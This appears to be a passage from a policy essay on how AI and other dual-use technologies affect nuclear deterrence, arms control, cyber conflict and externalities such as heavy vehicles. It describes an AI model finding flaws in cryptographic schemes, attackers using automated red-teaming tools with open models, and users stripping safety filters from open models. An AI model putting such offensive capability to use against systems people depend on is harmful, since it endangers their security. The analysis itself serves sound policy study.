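The most thorough recent study supports them. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, surveyed the technologies that analysts most often mention as threats to submarines. According to a seminar summary, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, he made order-of-magnitude estimates of what each could detect. ("SSBN" is the American navy's abbreviation for a nuclear-powered submarine that carries ballistic missiles.)

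| Technology | Sanchez's finding |
|---|---|
| Quantum sensors | No meaningful improvement, because they do not address what limits detection now |
| Advanced acoustic sensors | The same |
| Sensors in space | Would need advances far beyond what seems plausible |
| Laser detection (lidar) | The same |
| AI applied to passive sonar | A real but gradual improvement |

Sanchez concluded that a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades. He based his view of AI on unclassified research, so classified work could be further ahead.

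Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects the same technologies to protect submarines more than they threaten them. A navy can install and maintain sensors much more easily near its own coast than in a distant ocean, so Russia and China can use them to detect American submarines hunting theirs. The benefit of better algorithms is also limited, because sonar that picks up fainter sounds gives more false alarms. Despite improvements in signal processing, the distance at which passive sonar can detect a submarine seems to be shrinking. Nuclear submarines have occasionally collided because neither crew heard the other. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

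His argument is strongest for American submarines, which have tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean to hide in. Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to detect and stay in protected waters near home. However, the United States had 50 attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific to look for them in 2022, down from 96 in 1985, and it would need them for many other tasks in a war.

Those who expect submarines to lose their ability to hide often point to China. In *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, Graham and Singer describe a five-layer network of sensors, from the seabed to space, that China is building across the western Pacific. The network could make those waters dangerous for American and allied submarines. It is also the kind of home-water defence that Stefanick expects, and it may affect the nuclear balance mainly by making Chinese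 missile submarines safer, because American missile submarines do not have to enter the area.

Winter-Levy mentioned one period when submarines were vulnerable. From the 1960s to the 1980s the United States was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow gaps such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. No nuclear war followed, but the Soviet Union also had missiles on land, so losing its submarines would not have disarmed it. The episode suggests that governments can tolerate a weakness in one part of their forces, but it is weak evidence of what they would do if every part became vulnerable at once.

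### Mobile launchers and command systems

Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. AI looks better suited to finding these trucks, because American satellites and aircraft probably collect more images than analysts can look at, and programmers can train their software on pictures of the launchers China shows at public parades. An attacker would not need exact positions, since in most unclassified models it bombards the whole area where a launcher might be. Software that narrows down that area reduces the number of warheads needed.

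*Hide and Seek*, an MIT thesis, estimated that following the trucks by radar from space would take 50 or more satellites, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars, and found that cheap or already available countermeasures would defeat the satellites. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, argued that other scholars had vastly underestimated how hard the trucks are to track because they assumed that the crews would operate them badly. According to Lalwani, competent crews could, for example, put netting over roads, build decoy trucks and move at night or under cloud. In a crisis, their government could also shoot down satellites to open gaps in the coverage, though that would be very provocative.

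An attacker might instead try to stop the order to retaliate from getting through. The United States commands its nuclear forces through more than 150 separate systems, and some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground that could survive a direct hit. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the country has been destroyed. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to weaken such arrangements, and also the hardest to assess.

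Hacking could be dangerous well before it can disarm anyone. Zwetsloot and Dafoe pointed out that states already feel pressure to break into each other's networks before any conflict begins, and that AI could increase this pressure if it helps attackers more than defenders. A government that found an intruder in its nuclear command network might reasonably take it for the start of an attack. The intruders could not test their software on the real network without risking that reaction, so they would never be sure it worked.

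### The case for vulnerability

Pimpale (2026) makes the best recent case on the other side in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. The paper lists six things an attacker would have to do at once: prevent the enemy from launching on warning, destroy the submarines, the mobile launchers and the silos, shoot down any surviving missiles, and overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons. Pimpale argues that these tasks are physically possible but have so far been too expensive, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by about 90%.

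The country with the best AI could then outspend its rivals' defences. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI cuts the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 while missiles still cost $1 million, the defender gains the advantage. Missile defence is currently expensive. Winter-Levy mentions proposals to spend around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Concerns about the economics of missile defence led the United States and the Soviet Union to limit it in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

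Pimpale's figures do not quite reach a tenfold saving. They come from the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28% to 48% of their money on research and development and another 21% or 22% on administration and sales. If AI did all of that work for free, their costs would fall by 50% to 70%. Cutting total costs to a tenth would also require production costs to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale argues that much of the production cost is office work too. For example, a star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

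Making satellites cheaper also doesn't make them better at detecting objects underwater. Pimpale proposes large fleets of radar satellites to detect wakes and laser satellites to detect submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. Sanchez thinks these methods, among others, would need implausible advances. If Sanchez is right about the physics, more satellites would mostly produce more false alarms. For tracking mobile launchers, the radar system in *Hide and Seek* would cost a few tens of billions of dollars at a tenth of the price. A large country could afford that, but the countermeasures would still be cheap.

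These forecasts are much more convincing for the next several years than for the 2040s. Sanchez and Stefanick judged technologies that people can already describe, but an AI system that does research much faster than people do might find a method nobody has thought of. Lalwani accepts that a very rapid advance in AI could change her conclusion, because the defender might have no time to respond.

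If one country did pull far ahead, its rivals would have a reason to start a preventive war before the lead became decisive. Fearon's model also covers this case. Suppose that B would win a war half the time today but only one time in ten in a few years. If B fights now, it can expect 0.35 of the prize from then on, after subtracting 0.15 for the losses of war. If it waits, A will soon be strong enough to take nearly everything, and nothing would make A keep a promise to be generous. Powell (2006) found the same basic mechanism at work in preventive war and pre-emptive attack.

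The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this reasoning to a race for superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of war before anyone wins. Pimpale is less specific, but says that a country that has fallen behind would have to act early, for instance by sabotaging its rival's supply chain or training runs. Bombing data centres would probably start a war.

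### How a war could follow with no malfunction

AI can raise the risk of a missile launch without failing or firing a weapon itself. Suppose one government uses AI to analyse sonar recordings and satellite images, and the software works correctly. A rival hears of the programme, fears for its submarines and launchers, and orders its forces to launch as soon as radar detects incoming missiles. A year later, the two countries quarrel over an island. The rival's radar picks up something ambiguous, and its leaders have a few minutes to decide whether to use their missiles or risk losing them. Any order to launch would come from people, and the missiles could be decades old.

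The rival's fear matters even if the tracking does not work. Pimpale expects governments to react long before anyone could carry out a disarming strike, by building more weapons, relying more on launch on warning and preparing to attack satellites. Germany similarly reacted to Russia's Polish railways before they were built. Pimpale gives no example of a government that has changed its alert procedures because of AI, so this remains a forecast.

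A government that fears its submarines can be found could invest in quieter submarines, more decoys and deeper bunkers, which would let it wait in a crisis. It could also adopt a faster launch procedure, which is probably quicker to put in place but would give it less time to think. If Sanchez and Stefanick are right that nobody could find the submarines, a government that chose faster launch because of talk about transparent oceans would be accepting a greater risk of accidental war to guard against a threat that did not exist.

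## Dual-use technologies that make intentions hard to read

Governments often have to react to a technology before they know how its owner intends to use it. When the same equipment serves peace and war, or defence and attack, a cautious country and an aggressive one may buy the same things, so neighbours who see the purchases learn little about either country's intentions. Dual use also lets dangerous abilities spread, because people develop them for good reasons and they then reach others who use them to do harm.

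Dual-use technologies can make intentions hard to read and can spread to criminals, but these effects can occur separately. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations could also make material for bombs, so its purpose is ambiguous, but ordinary criminals will not own one. Voice-cloning software has spread to fraudsters, whose purpose in using it is clear.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its neighbour is planning an attack, and is watching to see whether the neighbour builds a railway to the border. If nine in ten aggressive neighbours would build one and only one in ten peaceful ones would, seeing the railway should raise the estimate to 69%, and seeing none should lower it to just under 3%. But if peaceful neighbours would build the railway just as often, to carry grain, the estimate should stay at 20% either way. A peaceful neighbour that gave up the railway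 would then lose the grain trade without reassuring the government.

### Jervis's four cases

Jervis's 1978 article on the security dilemma sorts situations by two questions. The first is whether attack has the advantage, meaning it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to protect one's own. The second is whether the weapons and policies that protect a country also enable it to attack. If they do not, a country can make itself safer without threatening others, and the security dilemma almost disappears.

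| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers cannot tell offensive from defensive forces** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors and have reason to strike first | A milder security dilemma: new weapons protect their owner more than they threaten others |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression may pay; peaceful states get some warning of it | Doubly stable |

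Jervis thought that most periods of history came closest to the milder dilemma. Fortifications usually made attack harder than defence, but the armies and mobile guns that supported them could also advance. Europe before 1914 resembled the doubly dangerous case, largely because its leaders overestimated the advantage of attacking. Jervis argued that it would have been doubly stable if they had understood the available technology. This is hard to reconcile with his remark that nobody could have told offensive from defensive weapons in Europe for most of the period between 1871 and 1914. If that remark is right, a better understanding of machine guns and trenches would have left Europe with the milder dilemma.

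When observers can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defence, peaceful states can recognise one another and get early warning of an aggressor. They can also agree to ban the weapons that are most useful for attack. Jervis noted that new transport links cause more alarm if they have no commercial value, which is why the long railway platforms that Germany built in quiet border villages attracted attention. Observers could have inferred much less from a railway between a coal mine and a port. But governments tend to underestimate how threatening they look, so they may mistake a frightened neighbour's precautions for aggression.

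Diplomats at the disarmament conferences between the world wars disagreed about whether anyone could distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought that a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, answered that some weapons were clearly one or the other, even if nobody could define the exact boundary.

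There are good examples for both views. A fortress cannot invade another country, and most delegates agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were particularly valuable to an attacker. But Egypt needed anti-aircraft missiles, which look purely defensive, to cover the battlefield when it attacked Israel in 1973. Forts can help an aggressor too. In 1936 Germany's foreign minister predicted that central European countries would rethink their foreign policies once German fortifications in the west kept the French army out.

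Jervis's scheme suits weapons better than railways or computers, because a neighbouring state must first work out whether a railway or computer has a military purpose.

### Telling civilian from military use

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe studied how this problem affects arms control. Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, so dual use alone cannot explain why governments have managed to limit some weapons and not others. Vaynman and Volpe explained the difference with two variables.

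They called the first "distinguishability", meaning how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether civilian and military versions are developed in the same way, where their owners put them, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. A battleship has heavy armour and large guns that cargo ships lack, but many military drones look the same as civilian ones.

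The second variable is integration, which is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Integration affects what an inspector could learn. Someone who inspects a nuclear power station learns about the country's nuclear programme and not much else. Someone who visits a commercial drone factory to check that it makes no armed drones might also learn trade secrets and how the country would expand production in a war.

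An arms control treaty has to give each side enough information to detect cheating without exposing the other side's unrelated secrets. If a technology's civilian and military uses look alike, inspectors need to see more. If the technology is also widely used, inspections are more likely to expose those secrets. Vaynman and Volpe called this combination a "dead zone", in which a treaty would need intrusive inspections that no government could safely allow.

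To test this, they classified 24 kinds of weapons and weapon platforms. Some of these changed over time, which gave 29 episodes in all.

| Kind of technology | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, few uses | 2 | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970 |
| Hard to distinguish, few military uses | 6 | 3 | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons |
| Easy to distinguish, widely used | 16 | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery |
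| Hard to distinguish, widely used | 5 | 1 | Cyber weapons, satellites since 1970 |

The only agreement in the last row is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system for checking compliance. The row above has 16 agreements, three of which victors imposed on defeated countries.

Vaynman and Volpe coded 23 of the 29 episodes as strongly supporting the theory and none as contradicting it. This probably overstates the evidence. For example, motor vehicles are one of the five dead-zone episodes, but the study lists no attempt to negotiate limits on them. If no government wanted such a treaty, its absence does not show that inspections were the obstacle. In a similar case, hypersonic missiles, Vaynman and Volpe treated the evidence as neutral because other factors made limits unattractive. The histories of individual technologies are more convincing than the totals.

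### Rockets, satellites and reactors

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the Americans asked to inspect both. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed.

By the early 1970s, space rockets had become larger and still took off from well-known sites above ground, while missiles had moved into hardened silos. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on missile limits.

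Other scholars credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that American intelligence had already found the main Soviet space facilities by 1962, but analysts could not tell the space programme from the missile programme.

Satellites, by contrast, became harder to distinguish from weapons. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans strategic weapons in orbit, has no provisions for verification, because American officials were confident that they could recognise such weapons themselves. During the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union both developed spacecraft that could manoeuvre up to a satellite and dock with it, which meant they could either repair it or sabotage it. When the two governments began to discuss a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978, the Soviets repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans regarded the Shuttle as civilian but struggled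 to prove it.

By then armies and companies also relied on satellites for many purposes, so inspections would have revealed a great deal. In a 1984 report, the Reagan administration gave both problems as reasons against a comprehensive ban. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989.

The first talks stalled before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and in June of that year the same two governments signed a treaty limiting their long-range missiles. This makes worsening relations a less likely explanation for the failure. The comparison between the missile and anti-satellite negotiations is the best evidence in the study, because the technologies differed while the political relationship was the same. It does not rule out that one side valued anti-satellite weapons more than a treaty.

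Governments can sometimes tolerate ambiguity about a technology's purpose, as they have with nuclear technology. The CIA warned in 1957 that a country with a sizeable civilian nuclear programme could start making weapons with relatively little extra investment. Yet under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, many countries let international inspectors into their nuclear plants. West German officials worried that inspectors sent by the Soviets would steal industrial secrets, but those secrets concerned only nuclear technology. The officials also thought inspections would help by showing Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

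Railways can blur intentions even though Vaynman and Volpe classify railcars between 1914 and 1945 as easy to distinguish. Their study leaves out technologies that only move supplies or support other forces, so the entry can hardly refer to the ordinary trains that carried reservists in 1914. Those trains were in use everywhere and looked the same whether they carried farm workers or soldiers on leave, so they would fit better in the dead zone.

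The two authors expect AI to fall into the dead zone as well, because its purpose is hidden in code and because armies and companies will use it for many things. They suggest governments might do better to make rules about how countries behave than about what they possess, although governments could then respond only after the damage had occurred.

### Railways and cyber capabilities

Gavin, in *Crisis Instability and Preemption* (2017), asked what the railways of 1914 can teach people about cyber capabilities, the means of attacking or spying on computer systems. He found four similarities:

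- **Support for other forces:** neither technology wins wars by itself. Trains mattered because of the soldiers they carried, and a computer attack cannot occupy a country.
- **Civilian origins:** both transformed the economy, and it is sometimes hard to separate their civilian and military uses.
- **Connection:** both brought societies into closer contact, which may encourage peace but also exposes weaknesses.
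- **Speed:** both make war faster and leave leaders less time to decide.

For Gavin, the biggest difference between railways and cyber capabilities concerns mobilisation. Countries built and ran their railways in the open, so rivals could count the tracks and wagons and knew where a troop train had come from. Cyber capabilities depend mostly on software and skilled people. A government can develop them in secret and change them quickly, and its rivals can hardly measure them before it uses them. The victim of an attack may never learn who was responsible. Railways also needed a state's resources, whereas small groups can acquire cyber capabilities.

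Gavin also warned that political scientists took many of their ideas about crises from an account of 1914 that historians have since challenged. He wrote that railways did not cause the war and that analysts should look first at the political rivalries behind a crisis. He called the comparison with 1914 "an imperfect fit" at best. A study by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton drew its lessons for cyber attacks from epidemics, wildfires and food safety rather than from 1914.

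The first similarity is the strongest, and it is fairly reassuring. By Van Evera's reasoning about mobilisation, a secret head start is worthless unless it helps a side take or hold territory. A computer attack is easy to keep secret but takes no territory, so striking first helps mainly when a government has other forces ready to exploit the confusion it causes.

The point about speed is only partly right. In 1914 Joffre could tell the French cabinet how many miles France would lose with each day of delay, but nobody can similarly estimate the loss from delaying a computer attack. Gavin also acknowledges that such attacks take a long time to prepare. A government that does not know what it would lose by waiting may be calmer than Joffre was, or it may assume the worst.

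Gavin overstates the contrast between visible railways and hidden computers. He writes that with railways it is fairly clear who is mobilising and why. In July 1914 the purpose was often unclear, as with Russia's partial mobilisation. German leaders knew of Russia's railway plans for Poland but still had to guess the intention behind them. With computers a government has to guess both the plans and the intention, so the railway example probably understates how hard intentions are to read.

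Cyber capabilities are flexible, unlike troop trains, which were hard to redirect once they had started, so the idea of a "war by timetable" does not apply to them. Germany's fear of waiting may be more relevant. Knowledge of a flaw in an enemy's software becomes useless once someone repairs the flaw, just as Germany's lead in mobilisation would have disappeared once Russia had finished its railways. An attacker who expects a repair therefore has a reason to act early, and this pressure could grow if AI speeds up repairs. Gavin gives no example of a government that acted early for this reason.

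### AI that finds flaws

AI models have become good at finding weaknesses in software and in the mathematics behind it. Someone who finds a weakness can tell the owner or use it to break in, and the search looks much the same in both cases.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the AI company's researchers used a model called Claude Mythos Preview to study cryptography, the methods that keep online data private. One target was HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which show that a message or website is genuine. Its designers had built HAWK to withstand future quantum computers, and the United States' standards institute was considering it as a standard. It had survived two years of expert review. In 60 hours, and for about $100,000 in computing costs, the model found a weakness that halves the scheme's effective key length. For the smallest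 version of HAWK, the expected work needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions are still impractical to break.

The model also sped up an attack on a simplified version of AES, one of the world's most widely used ciphers, by a factor of 200 to 800. The simplified version uses 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds of scrambling. Neither discovery affects any system in use.

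Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the flaw in June, before it published the result in July, and they withdrew the scheme. Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, a post for the security company Entrust, took this as a sign that public review works. He was right in this case, because HAWK was still only a candidate. If banks had already relied on HAWK, a hostile government that found the same flaw could have kept it secret and used it. Anthropic recognises this problem and says that researchers, companies and governments need to work out what to do when a model finds a weakness in a system people depend on.

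Such discoveries no longer require a specialist. The researcher who guided the work on HAWK had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the relevant branch of cryptography. Checking a result can take longer than finding it. The model took about a week to develop the AES attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident that it was correct. The HAWK result was easier to check because the researchers could run the attack. Slow checking may favour attackers, who need only one method that works, while the people who maintain a standard have to examine every plausible claim.

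Anthropic also gave the American government and companies advance copies of its results. Keeping a dangerous discovery within a small group is a sensible way to stop it from spreading, but it makes intentions harder to read, because a foreign government that learns of the arrangement cannot tell what else the company has found or whether American agencies are using its discoveries.

### From testing tools to attacks

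Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, had expected that the ability would spread. In a forecast for the years to 2027, it said capable open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, would probably make it easier to build tools for both defence and attack.

Defenders seem to have benefited first. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that by September 2026 software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, with no comparable rise in attacks. Early in November Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) added that experts had still not seen a matching rise in the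 number of flaws attackers exploited.

Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in attacks using AI since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers combined cheap, capable open models, or illegally resold access to other models, with software for automated hacking. Developers built this software for "red teaming", in which an organisation has its own systems attacked to find weak points. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use the most prominent of these tools.

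The two November statements are compatible because the attackers exploited weaknesses that, according to the NCSC, were already familiar. The NCSC thought the tools gave them no ability beyond what a typical attacker could already obtain. AI mainly made the attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough, but it also made them noisy and therefore easy to detect. The NCSC concluded that good security practice would prevent "nearly everything" it had seen.

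This is good evidence that ordinary defences are still useful despite AI, but weaker evidence that organisations are safe, because many do not follow good practice. The NCSC pointed out that a mistake that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. Its sample also includes only attacks that somebody noticed, and it warned that future tools may be harder to detect. Dave Chismon, one of its senior technologists, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, partly because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

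The NCSC's advice became more urgent on 1 December, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the test contained no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC told organisations to reassess their risk and expose fewer systems to the internet. Its reassuring judgement in November applies to the tools attackers were using then, and attackers may soon have better ones.

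### Where the spread of an ability becomes misuse

All the AI-driven attacks that the NCSC described are misuse, which begins when somebody uses a testing tool to do harm. The programmers who wrote the tool to test their clients' defences did not misuse anything, and neither did the researchers who published the open models.

The usual remedy for misuse is to stop the person responsible. For example, Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These were only some of its bans, so the figure does not measure how common such misuse is. A company can close an account only if it runs the model itself. Someone who has downloaded an open model has no account to close and can often remove its safeguards. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) notes that users could disable the safety filter in early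 versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting a few lines of code.

The supply of these abilities is still a structural problem. Arresting one attacker leaves the tools available to everyone else. A developer with a long lead could delay the spread considerably by not publishing its model. If a competitor has already released a nearly equal model, holding back would achieve little, and the developer would lose users and reputation. The makers of testing software face a more basic difficulty, because a tool that could not break into anything would be useless for testing defences.

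Restricting access can also harm defenders. A measure that keeps an ability from people who would misuse it may keep it from even more people who would use it well, which Anderljung and Hazell call the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff". They think restrictions are justified when the possible harm is great, other measures are not enough, and there is a way to target the dangerous uses. The last condition is hard to meet for AI that finds flaws, since defenders need the same ability as attackers.

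With some other dangers, governments can intervene at a later step. A person who uses AI to design a poison still has to obtain the ingredients, and officials can control their sale. Breaking into a computer requires few such materials, but it requires a weakness in the target. Anderljung and Hazell mention that defenders who kept finding and repairing flaws could eventually make their software invulnerable, if flawless code is possible. The NCSC's advice follows the same approach more modestly. Organisations that repair their systems are safer even if attackers keep their tools.

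## Private gains and public harms

A technology can do harm even when nobody is using it against an opponent, as in a war or a break-in, if each user gains from it and most of the harm falls on other people. Economists have measured this kind of externality in detail for heavy cars and very fast share trading. Some AI researchers expect the same pattern on a much larger scale as firms and governments replace people with machines.

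### A model with ten users

Suppose that n people can each adopt a technology. Adopting it brings the adopter a benefit b and causes harm c, which all n people share equally. The adopter's own share of that harm is only c/n, so the adopter gains overall whenever b > c/n. But if everyone adopts, each person bears c/n from each of the n adopters, or c in total. Everyone is then worse off than if no one had adopted if b < c.

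With n = 10, b = 3 and c = 10, an adopter gains 3 and bears 1 of the harm it causes, so adopting leaves it 2 better off. When all ten adopt, each gains 3 but bears 10 in harm, a net loss of 7.

| People who adopt | Result for each adopter | Result for each abstainer | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | −7 |
| 5 | −2 | −5 | −35 |
| 9 | −6 | −9 | −63 |
| 10 | −7 | – | −70 |

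If one person abstains while the other nine adopt, that person ends at −9 instead of −7, and the group's total improves only from −70 to −63. In a group of 1,000 with the same b and c, one abstainer would improve the total only from −7,000 to −6,993. The harm is structural by the counterfactual test, and more clearly so in the larger group.

A government could ban the technology, or it could charge each adopter 9, which is the harm that falls on the other nine. Economists call this a corrective tax, because it makes adopters take into account all the harm they cause. Nobody would pay 9 for a net gain of 2, but a person for whom the technology was worth 12 would pay the tax and still be 2 better off. The group would benefit too, since 12 is more than the total harm of 10, and a ban would lose that benefit. If the technology were worth 12 to everyone, all ten would adopt it and each would end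 up 2 better off, so a large external harm is not in itself a reason to give up a technology.

Agreement is often harder to reach than it is in the model. All ten users would vote for a rule that stopped them all, because they are also the victims. If the harm fell on outsiders, the users would not have that reason to support the rule.

### Heavy cars

When two vehicles collide, extra weight protects the people in the heavier one and endangers the people in the other. *Pounds that Kill* (Anderson and Auffhammer, 2011) measured the danger to others using police reports of crashes in eight American states between 1989 and 2005. Anderson and Auffhammer looked up each vehicle's weight from its identification number and had both weights for collisions involving 4.8 million vehicles.

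"Pounds That Kill" estimates how the chance of a death in one vehicle in a collision depends on the weight of the other, treating each vehicle in turn as the one hit. The estimates account for the weight of the vehicle hit, the weather, the type of road, the drivers' age and sex, seat belt use and the city. In the preferred estimate, another 1,000 pounds (about 450 kg) in the other vehicle raised the chance of a death by 0.11 percentage points, or 47%.

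To check whether heavy vehicles simply attract aggressive drivers, Anderson and Auffhammer looked at collisions between vehicles of nearly equal weight. If the drivers were to blame, two heavy vehicles should have produced far more deaths than two light ones, but the difference was close to zero. They also compared older and newer versions of the same model, reasoning that a redesign changes the weight more than it changes who buys the vehicle, and found an increase of 58% per 1,000 pounds. A third method used the weight of extra passengers and gave 46%. Aggressive drivers' preference for heavy vehicles is unlikely to explain that result, though Anderson and Auffhammer acknowledge that drivers might behave differently with a full car.

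In estimates that adjusted for drivers' age, an extra 1,000 pounds also lowered the chance of a death in one's own vehicle by about 0.10 percentage points. This was almost exactly as much as it raised the chance in the other vehicle, so weight mostly moved the risk from one vehicle to the other. Anderson and Auffhammer therefore think the main waste in this "arms race" is the money people spend on building and fuelling bigger vehicles, and that total deaths might change little if the whole fleet became lighter.

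The balance looks worse for pickups, SUVs and minivans, which Americans call light trucks. White estimated in *The "Arms Race" on American Roads* that when drivers switch from cars to light trucks, crashes that kill people outside the trucks rise by 3,700 a year, while crashes that kill people inside them fall by only 1,400. Anderson and Auffhammer found that being hit by a light truck was deadlier than its weight alone would explain, possibly because of its height and stiff frame.

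To put a price on the harm, they imagined a driver who buys a 3,616-pound car, the average weight in 2005, instead of a 2,953-pound car, the average in 1989. The extra weight causes 0.000027 more deaths a year in other vehicles, or about one death a year for every 37,000 such drivers. At $5.8 million per life, the US Department of Transportation's value at the time, the harm costs $154 per driver per year. No driver would notice an effect this small, but across the country it adds up to $35 billion a year.

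The 2014 published version of *Pounds That Kill* puts the total external cost at $136 billion a year, more than the estimated social cost of American carbon emissions. In the 2011 version, which put the total at $151 billion, about a third came from deaths of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Most of the rest came from comparing the average car with the lightest one on sale, which weighed 1,850 pounds. Neither part subtracts the protection that owners of heavier cars would lose by switching to lighter ones, so the totals don't measure what the country would save from such a switch.

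In 2009 American carmakers began to lower the energy-absorbing parts of their SUVs and pickups to line up with those of cars. They did so under a voluntary commitment that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body set up by insurers, had helped to arrange. In *Crash incompatibility between cars, SUVs, and pickups in 2017-2022*, Monfort compared fatal crashes between recent models before and after most of the fleet had changed. SUVs of more than 5,000 pounds had killed the drivers of cars they collided with at 1.9 times the rate that other cars did, and the ratio fell to 1.2. For pickups it fell from 2.5 to 1.9. The redesign could reduce the harm to people in other cars without a tax because part of that harm came from a mismatch that didn't benefit the owners of the SUVs and pickups.

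Weight still matters, but its effects now depend on how heavy the vehicle already is. IIHS's *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits* (2025) gives Monfort's estimates of how an extra 500 pounds changes the number of driver deaths per million vehicles registered for a year. The average vehicle in the study weighed 4,000 pounds.

| Vehicle that gains 500 pounds | Deaths of its own drivers | Deaths of drivers in cars it hits |
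|---|---|---|
| Car under 4,000 pounds | 17 fewer | Less than 1 more |
| SUV under 4,000 pounds | 13 fewer | 1 more |
| Pickup under 4,000 pounds | Less than 1 fewer | 4 more |
| Car over 4,000 pounds | 2 more | 2 more |
| SUV over 4,000 pounds | Less than 1 more | 2 more |
| Pickup over 4,000 pounds | Less than 1 fewer | 7 more |

By these figures, making a small car heavier is clearly worthwhile, even counting the people it might hit. Making a heavy pickup heavier hardly improves safety enough to set against the harm. An analysis by *The Economist*, summarised in SSTI's *The scramble for larger vehicles is putting more Americans’ lives in danger* (2024), similarly found that for every life that the heaviest 1% of SUVs and trucks save, more than a dozen people die in other vehicles. Monfort's rates count deaths per registered vehicle rather than per crash, so they partly reflect how and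 where people drive. Even so, they cast doubt on Anderson and Auffhammer's assumption that each additional pound does the same harm.

The phrase "arms race" also suggests that people buy heavier cars because others have done so. Duong and Scott (2025), in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?*, report "very limited evidence" that this happens. American safety ratings ignore weight because the crash tests imitate a collision between equally heavy vehicles. Using car sales in Texas, Duong and Scott estimated what buyers would do if the ratings took weight into account. If the average vehicle on the road became 100 pounds heavier, buyers would respond by choosing vehicles 7 pounds heavier. Even if each increase led to a further one in the same proportion, the original 100 pounds would grow to only about 107.5. The externality does not depend on this feedback, just as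 each person in the ten-user model adopts regardless of what the others do.

### Taxing weight

Anderson and Auffhammer explain why lawsuits and insurance, which could make owners of heavy vehicles pay for the danger they pose to others, mostly do not. A driver is liable only for negligence, so a careful owner of a three-ton pickup owes nothing extra for its weight. Few drivers could pay the full value of a life in any case. Only 7% of American families had more than $1 million in 2001, and when Anderson and Auffhammer wrote, 44 states required $25,000 or less of insurance for each person injured.

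Their first remedy is a tax on each mile driven, averaging 5.4 cents and rising by 2.1 cents for every additional 1,000 pounds of vehicle weight. The government would have to know how far each car had travelled, so they also considered a simpler tax on gasoline, which heavy cars burn faster. The two taxes differed by less than one cent a mile for 62% of the models they checked, and by less than two cents for 95%. In the 2014 version, they put the right gasoline tax at $0.97 a gallon. The government could return the money to the public, since the purpose is to change which cars people buy.

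The gasoline tax was a better substitute in 2011 than it is now. It favours heavy but efficient vehicles, and electric car owners would not pay it at all, even though batteries often make their cars heavier than comparable gasoline cars. Monfort's results also suggest charging little or nothing for weight below about 4,000 pounds and more above it. Some owners who chose heavy pickups for safety may be making a mistake that could be corrected without a tax, by learning that the last thousand pounds did not make them safer. But owners who need to tow a boat would still have no reason to consider the risk to others.

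### The speed race in share trading

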